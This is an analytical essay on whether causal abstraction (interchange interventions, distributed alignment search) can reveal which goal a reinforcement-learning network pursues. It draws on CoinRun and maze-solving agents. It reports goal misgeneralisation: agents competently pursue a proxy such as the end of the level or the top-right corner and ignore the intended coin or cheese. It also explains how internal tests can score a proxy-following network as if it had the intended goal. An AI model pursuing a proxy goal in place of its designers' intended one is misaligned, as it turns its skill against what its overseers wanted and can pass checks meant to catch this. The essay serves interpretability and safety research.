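# Can causal abstraction show that a neural network pursues a general goal?

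## What causal abstraction tests, and what it would mean to find a goal

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a complicated system is faithful to the system's internal workings as well as its outputs. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains, batteries and artificial neural networks. Its use on neural networks is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network through its internal computation. Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate every number that passes through it, but those numbers mean little to a human reader. With causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a short algorithm that the network might be using, then tests whether changing the network's internal values has the effects that the algorithm predicts.

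Such experiments appeal to people who want to know what an artificial agent is pursuing. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights towards actions that earn more. The designers choose the reward to express some goal, but a program that earns a high reward may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with that goal in training. Its behaviour in training would look the same either way. Testing its internals might distinguish the two cases.

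### Causal models and interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants, and everything downstream then recomputes. A neural network is a causal model in this sense, with each neuron as a variable and its weights and activation function as the mechanism. A short program is also a causal model. The researcher writes such a program, called the high-level model, as a guess at how the network computes its output.

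The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. It is False if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

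Here $X_1$ to $X_4$ are the shapes, each bracket is True or False, and $Z$ is the answer. An intervention on this model might force $Y_1$ to False for an input whose first two shapes match. $Z$ then flips, although the input has not changed.

Geiger and colleagues also build a small network for the task and set its weights by hand. Two input neurons encode each shape. In the first hidden layer, four neurons depend only on the first pair of shapes and four others only on the second pair. Comparing the network with the algorithm requires an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's activations to variables of the high-level model. Here the map assigns the first group of four neurons to $Y_1$ and the second group to $Y_2$, and leaves the later hidden neurons without a counterpart. The map must also translate activations into True and False. Whatever pattern the first four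 neurons show on an input is translated into the value that $Y_1$ has on that input. If two inputs with different values of $Y_1$ produced the same pattern, the map could not give that pattern a single value, and the abstraction would fail.

### One swap, step by step

The main test is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input (the base) but replace part of its internal state with the value that part had on another input (the source).

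Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). The researcher first runs the network on the source and records the activations of the four neurons that stand for $Y_2$. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but overwrites those four neurons with the recorded values once the first hidden layer has been computed. The remaining layers use the resulting mix of activations to produce an answer. The researcher then makes the matching change in the high-level model. $Y_1$ keeps its base value, True, because the two pentagons match, and $Y_2$ takes its source value, also True, because the two triangles match. The two values are equal, so the high-level model predicts True.

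This base and source make a good test because the correct answer for each on its own is False. If the four neurons carried only the final answer for the source, swapping them would be unlikely to produce True. The prediction depends on the network keeping separate results for the two pairs and combining them afterwards.

With three shapes in four positions, there are only 81 possible inputs. That makes 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one variable, and 531,441 for a swap of both variables, each from its own source. Geiger and colleagues checked them all by computer, and the network and the algorithm agree on every one. Such exhaustive checking is feasible only for toy examples.

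### Scoring the swaps and learning the map

For larger networks researchers report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Write $N(b \leftarrow s)$ for the network's output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $H(b \leftarrow s)$ for the high-level model's prediction. Over a set $D$ of tested pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b \leftarrow s) = H(b \leftarrow s)\,\big]$$

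where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between the outputs of the network and the model.

The score depends on the alignment map, and the right map is rarely as simple as matching a variable to a few particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes whether both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs True when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The high-level model has one variable for each input and joins them with "and".

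Suppose the map assigns $h_1$ to the first variable. The base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the model predicts True after the swap. In the network, $h_1$ takes its source value of 0.60 and $h_2$ keeps its base value of 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network answers False and the test fails. The network does contain the algorithm, but it is spread across both neurons because the hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, the two coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation gives a total of 1.88, so the network answers True.

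Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way of finding such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number $k$ of dimensions to swap. DAS then looks for an orthogonal matrix $R$, one that turns (or reflects) the space of activations without stretching it. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on base and source, the swapped state is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[\,(Rh_s)_{1 \ldots k}\,,\ (Rh_b)_{k+1 \ldots d}\,\big]$$

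The method rotates both states, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the other $d-k$ from the base, and rotates the result back. After each swap, it compares the network's output with the high-level model's prediction, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the difference. Training changes only $R$, not the network's weights or the high-level model. More recent work often trains just the $k$ directions it needs instead of a full rotation, as described in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does sums.

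In 2023 Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples, with random vectors in place of shapes, and that made no errors on held-out test items. They compared three high-level models. One has variables for both equalities. Another has a variable for the left equality only and leaves the rest to the final step. The last has a variable for the identity of the first object and nothing else. All three give the right answer on every input, so no amount of watching the network's answers could decide between them. The swaps gave these scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and an intervention size of 8, where 0.50 is what guessing would earn:

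| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer fits the two-equality algorithm perfectly (1.00), and the identity model does no better than chance (0.52). The good score for "left equality only" is consistent with this, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. A brute-force search over blocks of neurons reached at best 0.60 for the two-equality model. The figures should be discounted a little because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that trained the rotation. But the gap between 1.00 and 0.52 is far too large to be explained that way, and it is the reason to hope that swaps could also distinguish two goals that produce identical behaviour.

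### What a perfect score means

In its strict form, causal abstraction is a claim about every input and every intervention that the alignment map covers. Geiger and colleagues hope that a positive result could provide guarantees about how a model will behave, and a result that established the strict form would. But experimenters measure an average over a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a score such as IIA as an estimate of an expected value over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim. In Asiaee's example, each high-level variable has some probability of being included in the swap. Setting that probability to 0.1 tests whether the explanation survives mild tampering, while setting it to 0.5 tests whether it survives much more severe tampering.

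Sampling error is easy to reduce. By the standard bound that Asiaee uses, roughly 18,400 independently drawn swaps are enough to estimate the average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But drawing more swaps from the same distribution gives no information about inputs that the distribution leaves out. A high average can also hide a rare but important kind of failure.

The interventions are also limited. A swap can only install a state that some real input produces, because the replacement activations come from running the network on real inputs. In Geiger and colleagues' framework, the alignment map provides no translation for any other state of the intermediate variables. So a perfect IIA means that the network and the high-level model agree on the tested inputs and swaps, under the map that the researcher chose or trained.

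Even within that scope, the score doesn't show how the network represents the variable. In a second experiment in the 2023 paper, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a perfect score for a variable meaning "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal"). Geiger and colleagues then searched within the subspace they had found and could split it almost entirely into separate representations of the two words, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. The network was storing the two words there and judging entailment later. The same check on hierarchical equality found no separate representations of the two objects (scores of 0.50 to 0.51), so in that task the network does seem to store only whether the objects match.

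Two papers with overlapping authors question how much a match can establish. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even when the map is just a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the map can take any form.

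### Intended goals, proxy goals and goal misgeneralisation

The intended goal is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different target that coincided with it in training. In the video game CoinRun, the intended goal is to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, reaching that end is a proxy goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. If the agent instead acts incompetently in the new setting, it has failed in a more ordinary way, because its skills did not carry over.

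Separating the two failures formally requires a criterion for "competently pursues something". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) takes its criterion from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that the same system can be described mechanically or in terms of beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally long. For a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

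Orseau and colleagues turn this into arithmetic. A device is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. In their grid world that amounts to a lookup table: given the cell in front and the last move, make this next move. An agent is a system that one describes by the reward it tries to maximise. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of what the system did. Langosco and colleagues average over all candidate rewards $R$ and over all candidate devices $d$, each weighted by a prior $\eta$:

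$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum, the agent mixture, is large when some plausible goal would make the observed behaviour likely, and the right-hand sum, the device mixture, is large when some plausible fixed rule would. A common choice of $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with the reward it collects. A policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in a test environment unlike the training one, its reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its trajectories. Bayes' rule also ranks the goals the policy might be pursuing by their posterior probability, $\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto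 p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$.

Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location was classed as an agent with probability 0.9999, as was a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised one route and behaved randomly elsewhere scored 0.07. The mixtures therefore detect competence, and only the low reward shows that the first policy's competence is misdirected. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has limits. A sensible prior over goals is hard to write down, the sums become intractable in large environments, and some systems, such as groups of agents, do not fit the division into agents and devices.

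Both mixtures take only behaviour as input, which matters more for the present question. A system can therefore satisfy the definition without any component that represents a target. Langosco and colleagues also use "goal" for goal-directed behaviour, and Orseau and colleagues remark that it is tempting to say the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves wants to win, even though it is purely reactive and looks no moves ahead.

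### The question in three parts

Causal abstraction makes the stronger, internal claim testable. The high-level model now needs a variable $G$ for what the agent is trying to reach. In a simple version, $G$ is a location computed from the current observation, and the agent takes whichever step brings it closer to $G$. A swap replaces the value of $G$ in a base level with its value from a source level. If the model is right, the agent will then head towards the source's target from its current position in the base level.

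A high IIA for a causal model with a goal variable $G$ is evidence that the network contains such a variable, but only if the target varies across inputs. If the target is always the top-right corner, for example, the base and source inputs have the same value of $G$, so swapping it should change nothing. The test could therefore miss a fixed target that an agent strongly pursues.

If a network has a goal variable, we still need to test whether it is the intended one. Two high-level models can share the rule "step towards $G$" and differ only in how they compute $G$, one from the position of the coin and the other from the position of the far wall. Telling them apart requires discriminating pairs, each made up of a base and a source for which the models predict different outputs after the swap. Hierarchical equality again gives a simple case, with (square, square, triangle, triangle) as the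 source and (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) as the base. If the swapped variable is "left pair equal", it is True in both inputs, so the answer stays False. If the variable is the identity of the first object, the base becomes (square, pentagon, triangle, square), neither pair matches, and the answer changes to True.

If two hypotheses make different predictions on a fraction $\delta$ of the test pairs, their IIA scores can differ by at most $\delta$, because on every other pair the network matches both or neither. This bound holds even when each hypothesis gets its own best map from the same family. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous situation as one where almost no training levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy and almost all deployment levels do. If a researcher draws test pairs from those training levels, $\delta$ is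 close to zero, and the proxy gets nearly the same score as the intended goal.

The remaining question is whether the variable will govern behaviour on new inputs. Suppose the swaps did include discriminating pairs and the results favoured the coin as the goal. That finding would cover only the levels and swaps tested. On a new kind of level, the network might compute $G$ from some other feature, or another part of the network might determine the action. The hierarchical equality task has only 81 inputs, so a test can cover them all. A game that the agent sees as pixels has far too many possible screens to check, and designers worry about goal misgeneralisation because of the untested ones.

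## CoinRun: an agent that may want the coin or the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to collect a single coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the coin is at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies by hitting an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps.

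A program generates CoinRun's levels, so designers can train an agent on as many as they like. In one experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, an agent encountered about two million levels. The obstacles varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. In all of these levels, an agent heading for the coin would have behaved the same as one heading for the end of the level.

### What agents do when the coin moves

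Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the right-hand wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit a coin that was invisible to it. The trained agents ran past the coin to the end less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

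They also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Moving it in just 2% of the training levels made agents far less likely to run past it in the test, and moving it more often helped further. So these networks can learn to follow the coin, but the ordinary levels don't require it, because going right earns the same reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory. They averaged their results over ten training runs and tested on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward on the test levels whether the coin was visible or not. The agents were equally skilled at staying alive in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the coin. Here too, a little variety in training was enough to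 change the agents' behavior. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere in it.

An agent can often collect the coin without pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the standard way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a baseline program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. If the baseline ran on as many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is more than ten times its standard error, so it isn't chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent is just better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one of their levels, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in plain view behind it.

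Their own method generated two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a human chose the coin reward. After further training on that reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, and it turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall. These percentages are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

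A low coin count doesn't by itself show that an agent is pursuing the end of the level, since a clumsy agent would also miss the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore also measures the reward a policy would have earned if the proxy goal had been the real one. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it scores badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy in levels where the two differ. The evidence for this in CoinRun is strong, although "the end of the level" is a loose description that also covers "keep moving right" and "go to the wall".

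### Coin features inside a CoinRun network

All of that evidence comes from watching agents play. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined the internals of a network trained on the original game, where the coin is always at the end. The network takes in one 64×64-pixel image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a policy and a value, which estimates the probability of completing the level, discounted slightly for delay. After about two billion time steps of training, it failed roughly one level in 200.

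Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so each channel is a grid of numbers recording where some pattern occurs. They ran the network on a few thousand screens, used a standard factorisation method to find a small set of directions in the layer's activations, and looked at the image patches that activated each direction most strongly. One direction responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws, the ends of platforms, short left-facing walls and long left-facing walls. So the network seems to have one feature for the coin and others for walls like the one at the end of the level.

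The labels don't fully describe the features, however. The coin direction also responds strongly to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, which the game displays when the character is moving right at full speed. On one screen, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall. The network falsely detected it as a coin, and its value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step.

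Hilton and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributes to the value. Coins usually contribute positively, but the sizes are hard to interpret because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. In their toy example, the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the total would be the same on every training level.

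The coin feature doesn't show that this network was pursuing the coin, because a network can detect an object, and even raise its value estimate in response, without heading for it. When researchers later ran the same network on levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, except when it ran into the coin by accident. Those levels came from a slightly different edition of the game.

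Two other studies found less evidence that the network responds to the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared their network's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This result may not apply to the policy, which could rely on a different proxy.

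In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could call for help when the coin was in an unfamiliar place. They trained a second network to decide, at each step, whether the agent or an expert should act. When this network received the raw screen, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal activations, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

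That claim is stronger than their evidence supports. The helper was trained to earn reward, and a rule based on ledges earned a lot of it, so training may have done little to make the helper use whatever information about the coin was available. The two findings are also compatible. Trinh and colleagues took activations from near the end of their network, while the coin direction in *Understanding RL Vision* lies in the middle of a different one. A network could detect the coin early on and lose the information before it chooses an action.

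### Two models that always get the same score

Could interchange interventions show which goal a CoinRun network is following? The example below is hypothetical. In it, the target is on screen, so the network could compute the target's position from the current image. In the real game, the end of the level is off screen for much of the run.

The character always appears at the centre of the screen, so we can give every position relative to the character. Let $L$ be the layout of platforms and obstacles, $C$ the position of the coin, and $E$ the position of the end of the level, the spot by the wall where the coin lies in training. Both high-level models have a goal variable $G$ and choose the action $\mathrm{step}(L, G)$, the next move on a route through $L$ to $G$. They differ only in that "go to the coin" sets $G = C$ and "go to the end" sets $G = E$.

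Two training screens differ in where the level ends. In the base, the end is five squares to the right, on flat ground. In the source, it is on a ledge three squares to the right and four squares up. The researcher replaces the value of $G$ in the base with its value from the source. "Go to the coin" and "Go to the end" both predict that the character will jump to the right, because the coin and the end of the level are both on the ledge in the source.

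This holds for every pair of training screens. After a swap from source $s$ into base $b$, the models predict

$$H_{\text{coin}}(b \leftarrow s) = \mathrm{step}(L_b, C_s), \qquad H_{\text{end}}(b \leftarrow s) = \mathrm{step}(L_b, E_s)$$

On every training screen $C_s = E_s$, so the two models make identical predictions and must get the same IIA, whatever the network does. A network that always heads for the end gets a perfect score on both models, as does one that always heads for the coin. A network without any goal variable gets the same poor score on both.

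A better alignment map can't help. DAS trains its map on these same predictions, so searches for the coin model and the end model will find the same map if they start from the same place.

Choosing more demanding pairs may not help either. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of language models, uses only pairs for which the predicted output after the swap differs from the original. This is good practice, because otherwise a network can score well even if the swap has no effect on it. This filter would matter a lot in CoinRun, where the target is nearly always to the right and many swaps should change nothing. But the pair with the ledge passes the filter, since the predicted action changes from running to jumping, and it still can't separate the two goals, which only discriminating pairs can do.

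### How well the wrong goal can score

Suppose that the researcher adds some levels with the coin moved. Let $d$ be the share of discriminating pairs among all the pairs tested, and suppose that the network follows the proxy perfectly. Its output then equals $H_{\text{end}}(b \leftarrow s)$ after every swap, and "go to the end" scores 1. The intended model, "go to the coin", gets a point whenever its prediction happens to agree with the proxy's:

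$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{coin}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{\text{end}}(b \leftarrow s) = H_{\text{coin}}(b \leftarrow s)\,\big] = 1 - d$$

Suppose the coin has been moved in 10% of the source levels. The two models often predict the same action even in these levels, because a coin in the middle of the level may still be to the right of the character. If the predictions differ in 30% of these levels, then $d = 0.10 \times 0.30 = 3\%$, and the model with the wrong goal scores 97%.

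The score falls slowly as the share of moved coins rises. With the same 30%, a network that never heads for the coin gives these results:

| Source levels with a moved coin | Discriminating pairs ($d$) | Score for "go to the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 3% | 97% |
| 50% | 15% | 85% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |

Moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to change what Langosco and colleagues' agents learned. But if the coin were moved in 2% of a swap test's source levels, the wrong goal's score would fall by only 0.6 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

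These figures assume that the researcher uses one map for both models. If DAS searches for a separate map for the coin model, the search still includes the map that works for the end model, and it may find one that does better on the training pairs. So with its own best map, the wrong goal will score at least $1 - d$ on those pairs.

A similar problem arises outside games. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose ink colour tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, so that shape and colour could give different answers. The networks disagreed with the shape-based answer on 26% of the edits, as often as the colour-based answer does. A classifier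 that uses only colour would therefore match the shape-based answer on 100% of ordinary images and 74% of the edited ones.

They also prove that more observational data cannot solve this. If two candidate explanations agree on everything observed but disagree on a share $d$ of the possible interventions, a researcher who has only the observations cannot tell which is true. In the worst case, the researcher's choice will be wrong on at least $d/2$ of the interventions on average, no matter how many observations there are.

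So a researcher who reports an IIA for the intended goal should also report the score that a pure proxy-follower would get, $1 - d$. This score is a baseline, like the invisible coin. An IIA of 97% is not strong evidence for the coin if a network that ignores coins would also get 97%. Similarly, collecting 59% of coins is less impressive given that moving right at random collects 55%.

Better still, the researcher can score the discriminating pairs on their own. If $p_{\text{end}}$ and $p_{\text{coin}}$ are the shares of those pairs on which the network matches each model, and both models use the same map, then

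$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{end}} - \mathrm{IIA}_{\text{coin}} = d\,(p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{coin}})$$

because all the other pairs count equally for both. In the 97% example, $p_{\text{end}}$ is 1 and $p_{\text{coin}}$ is 0. Out of 1,000 swaps, about 30 contain all the evidence about which goal is right, and they all favour the end.

### Swapping the coin without the wall

The equal-score result covers only swaps of the whole goal variable. If the network represents the coin and the wall separately, a researcher could swap the coin's representation alone. This is the best argument for testing goals internally, because such a swap seems to need no new levels.

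Take the same two training screens. The researcher runs the network on the base and replaces only the activations that represent the coin's position. The network is now in a state that combines a wall five squares to the right on flat ground with a coin up on a ledge. No training level contains that combination. "Go to the coin" predicts a jump, while "go to the end" predicts that the character will keep running along the ground:

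$$H_{\text{coin}} = \mathrm{step}(L_b, C_s), \qquad H_{\text{end}} = \mathrm{step}(L_b, E_b)$$

Two training screens now form a discriminating pair whenever their targets require different moves through the base layout. The share $d$ rises from zero to a substantial value, even though the coin is at the end of the level in every image the network has received.

*Understanding RL Vision* gives some reason to think that this could work. Hilton and colleagues found separate directions for coins and for walls in their network, using only levels with the coin in its usual place. Swaps could also distinguish the two versions of the network in their toy example about the value estimate, which no amount of observation on training levels could do. If the researcher removes the coin's contribution and leaves the wall's, the value falls by 1 point in one version and by 3 in the other.

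It is hard to find the part of the network that represents the coin and not the wall. A researcher who uses DAS needs a list of base and source pairs whose correct answers after the swap are known in advance, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. When the coin's position is swapped, the correct answer is a step towards the coin in the source level, which in every training level is also a step towards the end of the source level.

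Suppose a researcher runs this search on a network that pursues only the end of the level. DAS looks for activations whose replacement sends the character towards the source's coin. The activations that represent the end will do this perfectly, so DAS will find them. The researcher will see a perfect score and report that the coin's position controls the agent, even though the swap changed the network's representation of where the end is. DAS can't avoid this error because nothing in its data distinguishes the coin's position from the end's.

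*Programmable Semantic Interventions* contains some indirect evidence that the pool of source inputs matters more than how they are paired with bases. In a test on a language model, curated matching of bases to sources helped little on its own, while taking the sources from a different pool lowered accuracy by 5.63 points. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the end, so even careful pairing cannot provide a source in which the two are apart.

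One could instead identify the coin direction by what it responds to, as Hilton and colleagues did. Some walls in CoinRun have no coin next to them, which helps distinguish a response to the coin from a response to the wall alone. But the paper's description of the architecture implies that each position in the layer they studied depends on a patch of about 24×24 pixels in the 64×64 image, so a patch centred on the coin will often include part of the wall beside it. The direction labelled "coin" might therefore respond to any coin or only to a coin with a wall on its right. The network's mistake over a yellow-brown shape next to a wall is consistent with either. To find out which, the researcher needs an image of a coin with no wall beside it.

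Even if a direction is correctly labelled, the network may also represent the same object in other ways. When Hilton and colleagues edited their network to remove the buzzsaw direction, deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, deaths rose to 32.20%. The edit had only about 40% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. If coins are similar, a swap will change only part of the coin's representation, and the rest will still encode the coin's position in the base, which is the end of the level. The character might then keep running to the end even if the network follows the coin.

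So both possible results are hard to interpret. If the character heads for the ledge, the swapped activations may also have carried the wall's position. If it keeps going along the ground, the swap may have missed some of the coin's representation. Khanzadeh and colleagues met a version of the second problem with their digit networks. Their method certifies how a network will respond to a family of interventions, but the certificate can be invalid without warning if the network bypasses the unit that the candidate explanations rely on. In that situation, twenty randomly chosen extra interventions refuted 69% of the certificates, so a modest check can expose the problem but misses many failures.

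Using inputs in which the coin and the end of the level are apart would remedy all of these problems. A researcher could erase the coin from a screen, paste it somewhere else and see which activations change. With enough of these images, DAS would have pairs on which the coin and the end require different answers, and the researcher could check whether the coin direction still works when the coin is away from a wall. The researcher would need only the edited images, not playable levels or a retrained agent.

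### What the test adds once the coin can move

The researcher can also show one of those edited pictures to the network and read off its action. If the coin is on the ledge and the agent runs along the ground towards the wall, that is evidence, without any swap, that it is pursuing the end of the level on that screen. If a swap that imitates the same arrangement gives the same result, it adds little evidence about what the agent will do there. If it gives a different result, the network's response to the picture itself is a better guide to the agent's behaviour.

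For the choice between the coin and the end, then, I think the internal test is close to redundant in CoinRun. <br>

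## The maze network that goes sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze game where the target's position varied a little during training, and other researchers have since studied the internals of one of the resulting networks.

A program generates the mazes. The agent, a mouse, starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward only by reaching a piece of cheese. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, but Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner, which is much the same result as in CoinRun.

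Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the top right, and trained separate agents with regions of size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect proxy.

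With a 5×5 region, walking to the corner and stopping there would often miss the cheese, so an agent has to respond to the cheese itself to do well. Training still doesn't distinguish "go to the cheese wherever it is" from "go to the top-right region, then to any cheese nearby", because both lead to the same square in every training maze. They lead to different squares only when the cheese lies outside the region.

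### What the agent does at a fork

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the network trained with the 5×5 region. A blog post with the same title (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023) had already described much of the work. The team wrote down predictions at various points during the project. The network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. Its input is a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze, so the cheese and the corner are both in view at every step, whereas the end of the level in CoinRun is not always in view.

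The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and then split at a square called the decision square. The agent's move there shows which way it is heading, so these mazes are useful for comparing the two goals.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where it had been in training. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

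On its own, that figure suggests that the network mostly kept the intended goal in new mazes, but it depends on the mix of maze sizes. Only a large maze has room for cheese far from the corner, so a sample with more large mazes would probably give a lower figure.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome of each run from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
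- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A logistic regression on these features predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". All three coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances is larger.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two features lowers it by less than a percentage point. In one maze from the blog post, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner. An agent that simply sought the cheese and preferred shorter paths would have no reason to behave like this.

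The evidence about straight-line distance to the cheese is weaker. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness attracts the agent even after accounting for the number of steps, but they are more cautious about this than about step distance. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886). The coefficient for straight-line distance is negative in the three-feature regression, but the paper's table for a six-feature regression lists it as positive. In similar networks trained with other regions, the coefficient is sometimes zero. An earlier regression in the blog post also included the distance from the decision square to the corner. Its coefficient had an unexpected sign, which the team later judged to be a statistical artefact.

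Mini and colleagues ran the regression on thirteen networks, trained with regions from 3×3 to 15×15, and found that all of them were less likely to go to cheese that was further from the corner. The networks trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

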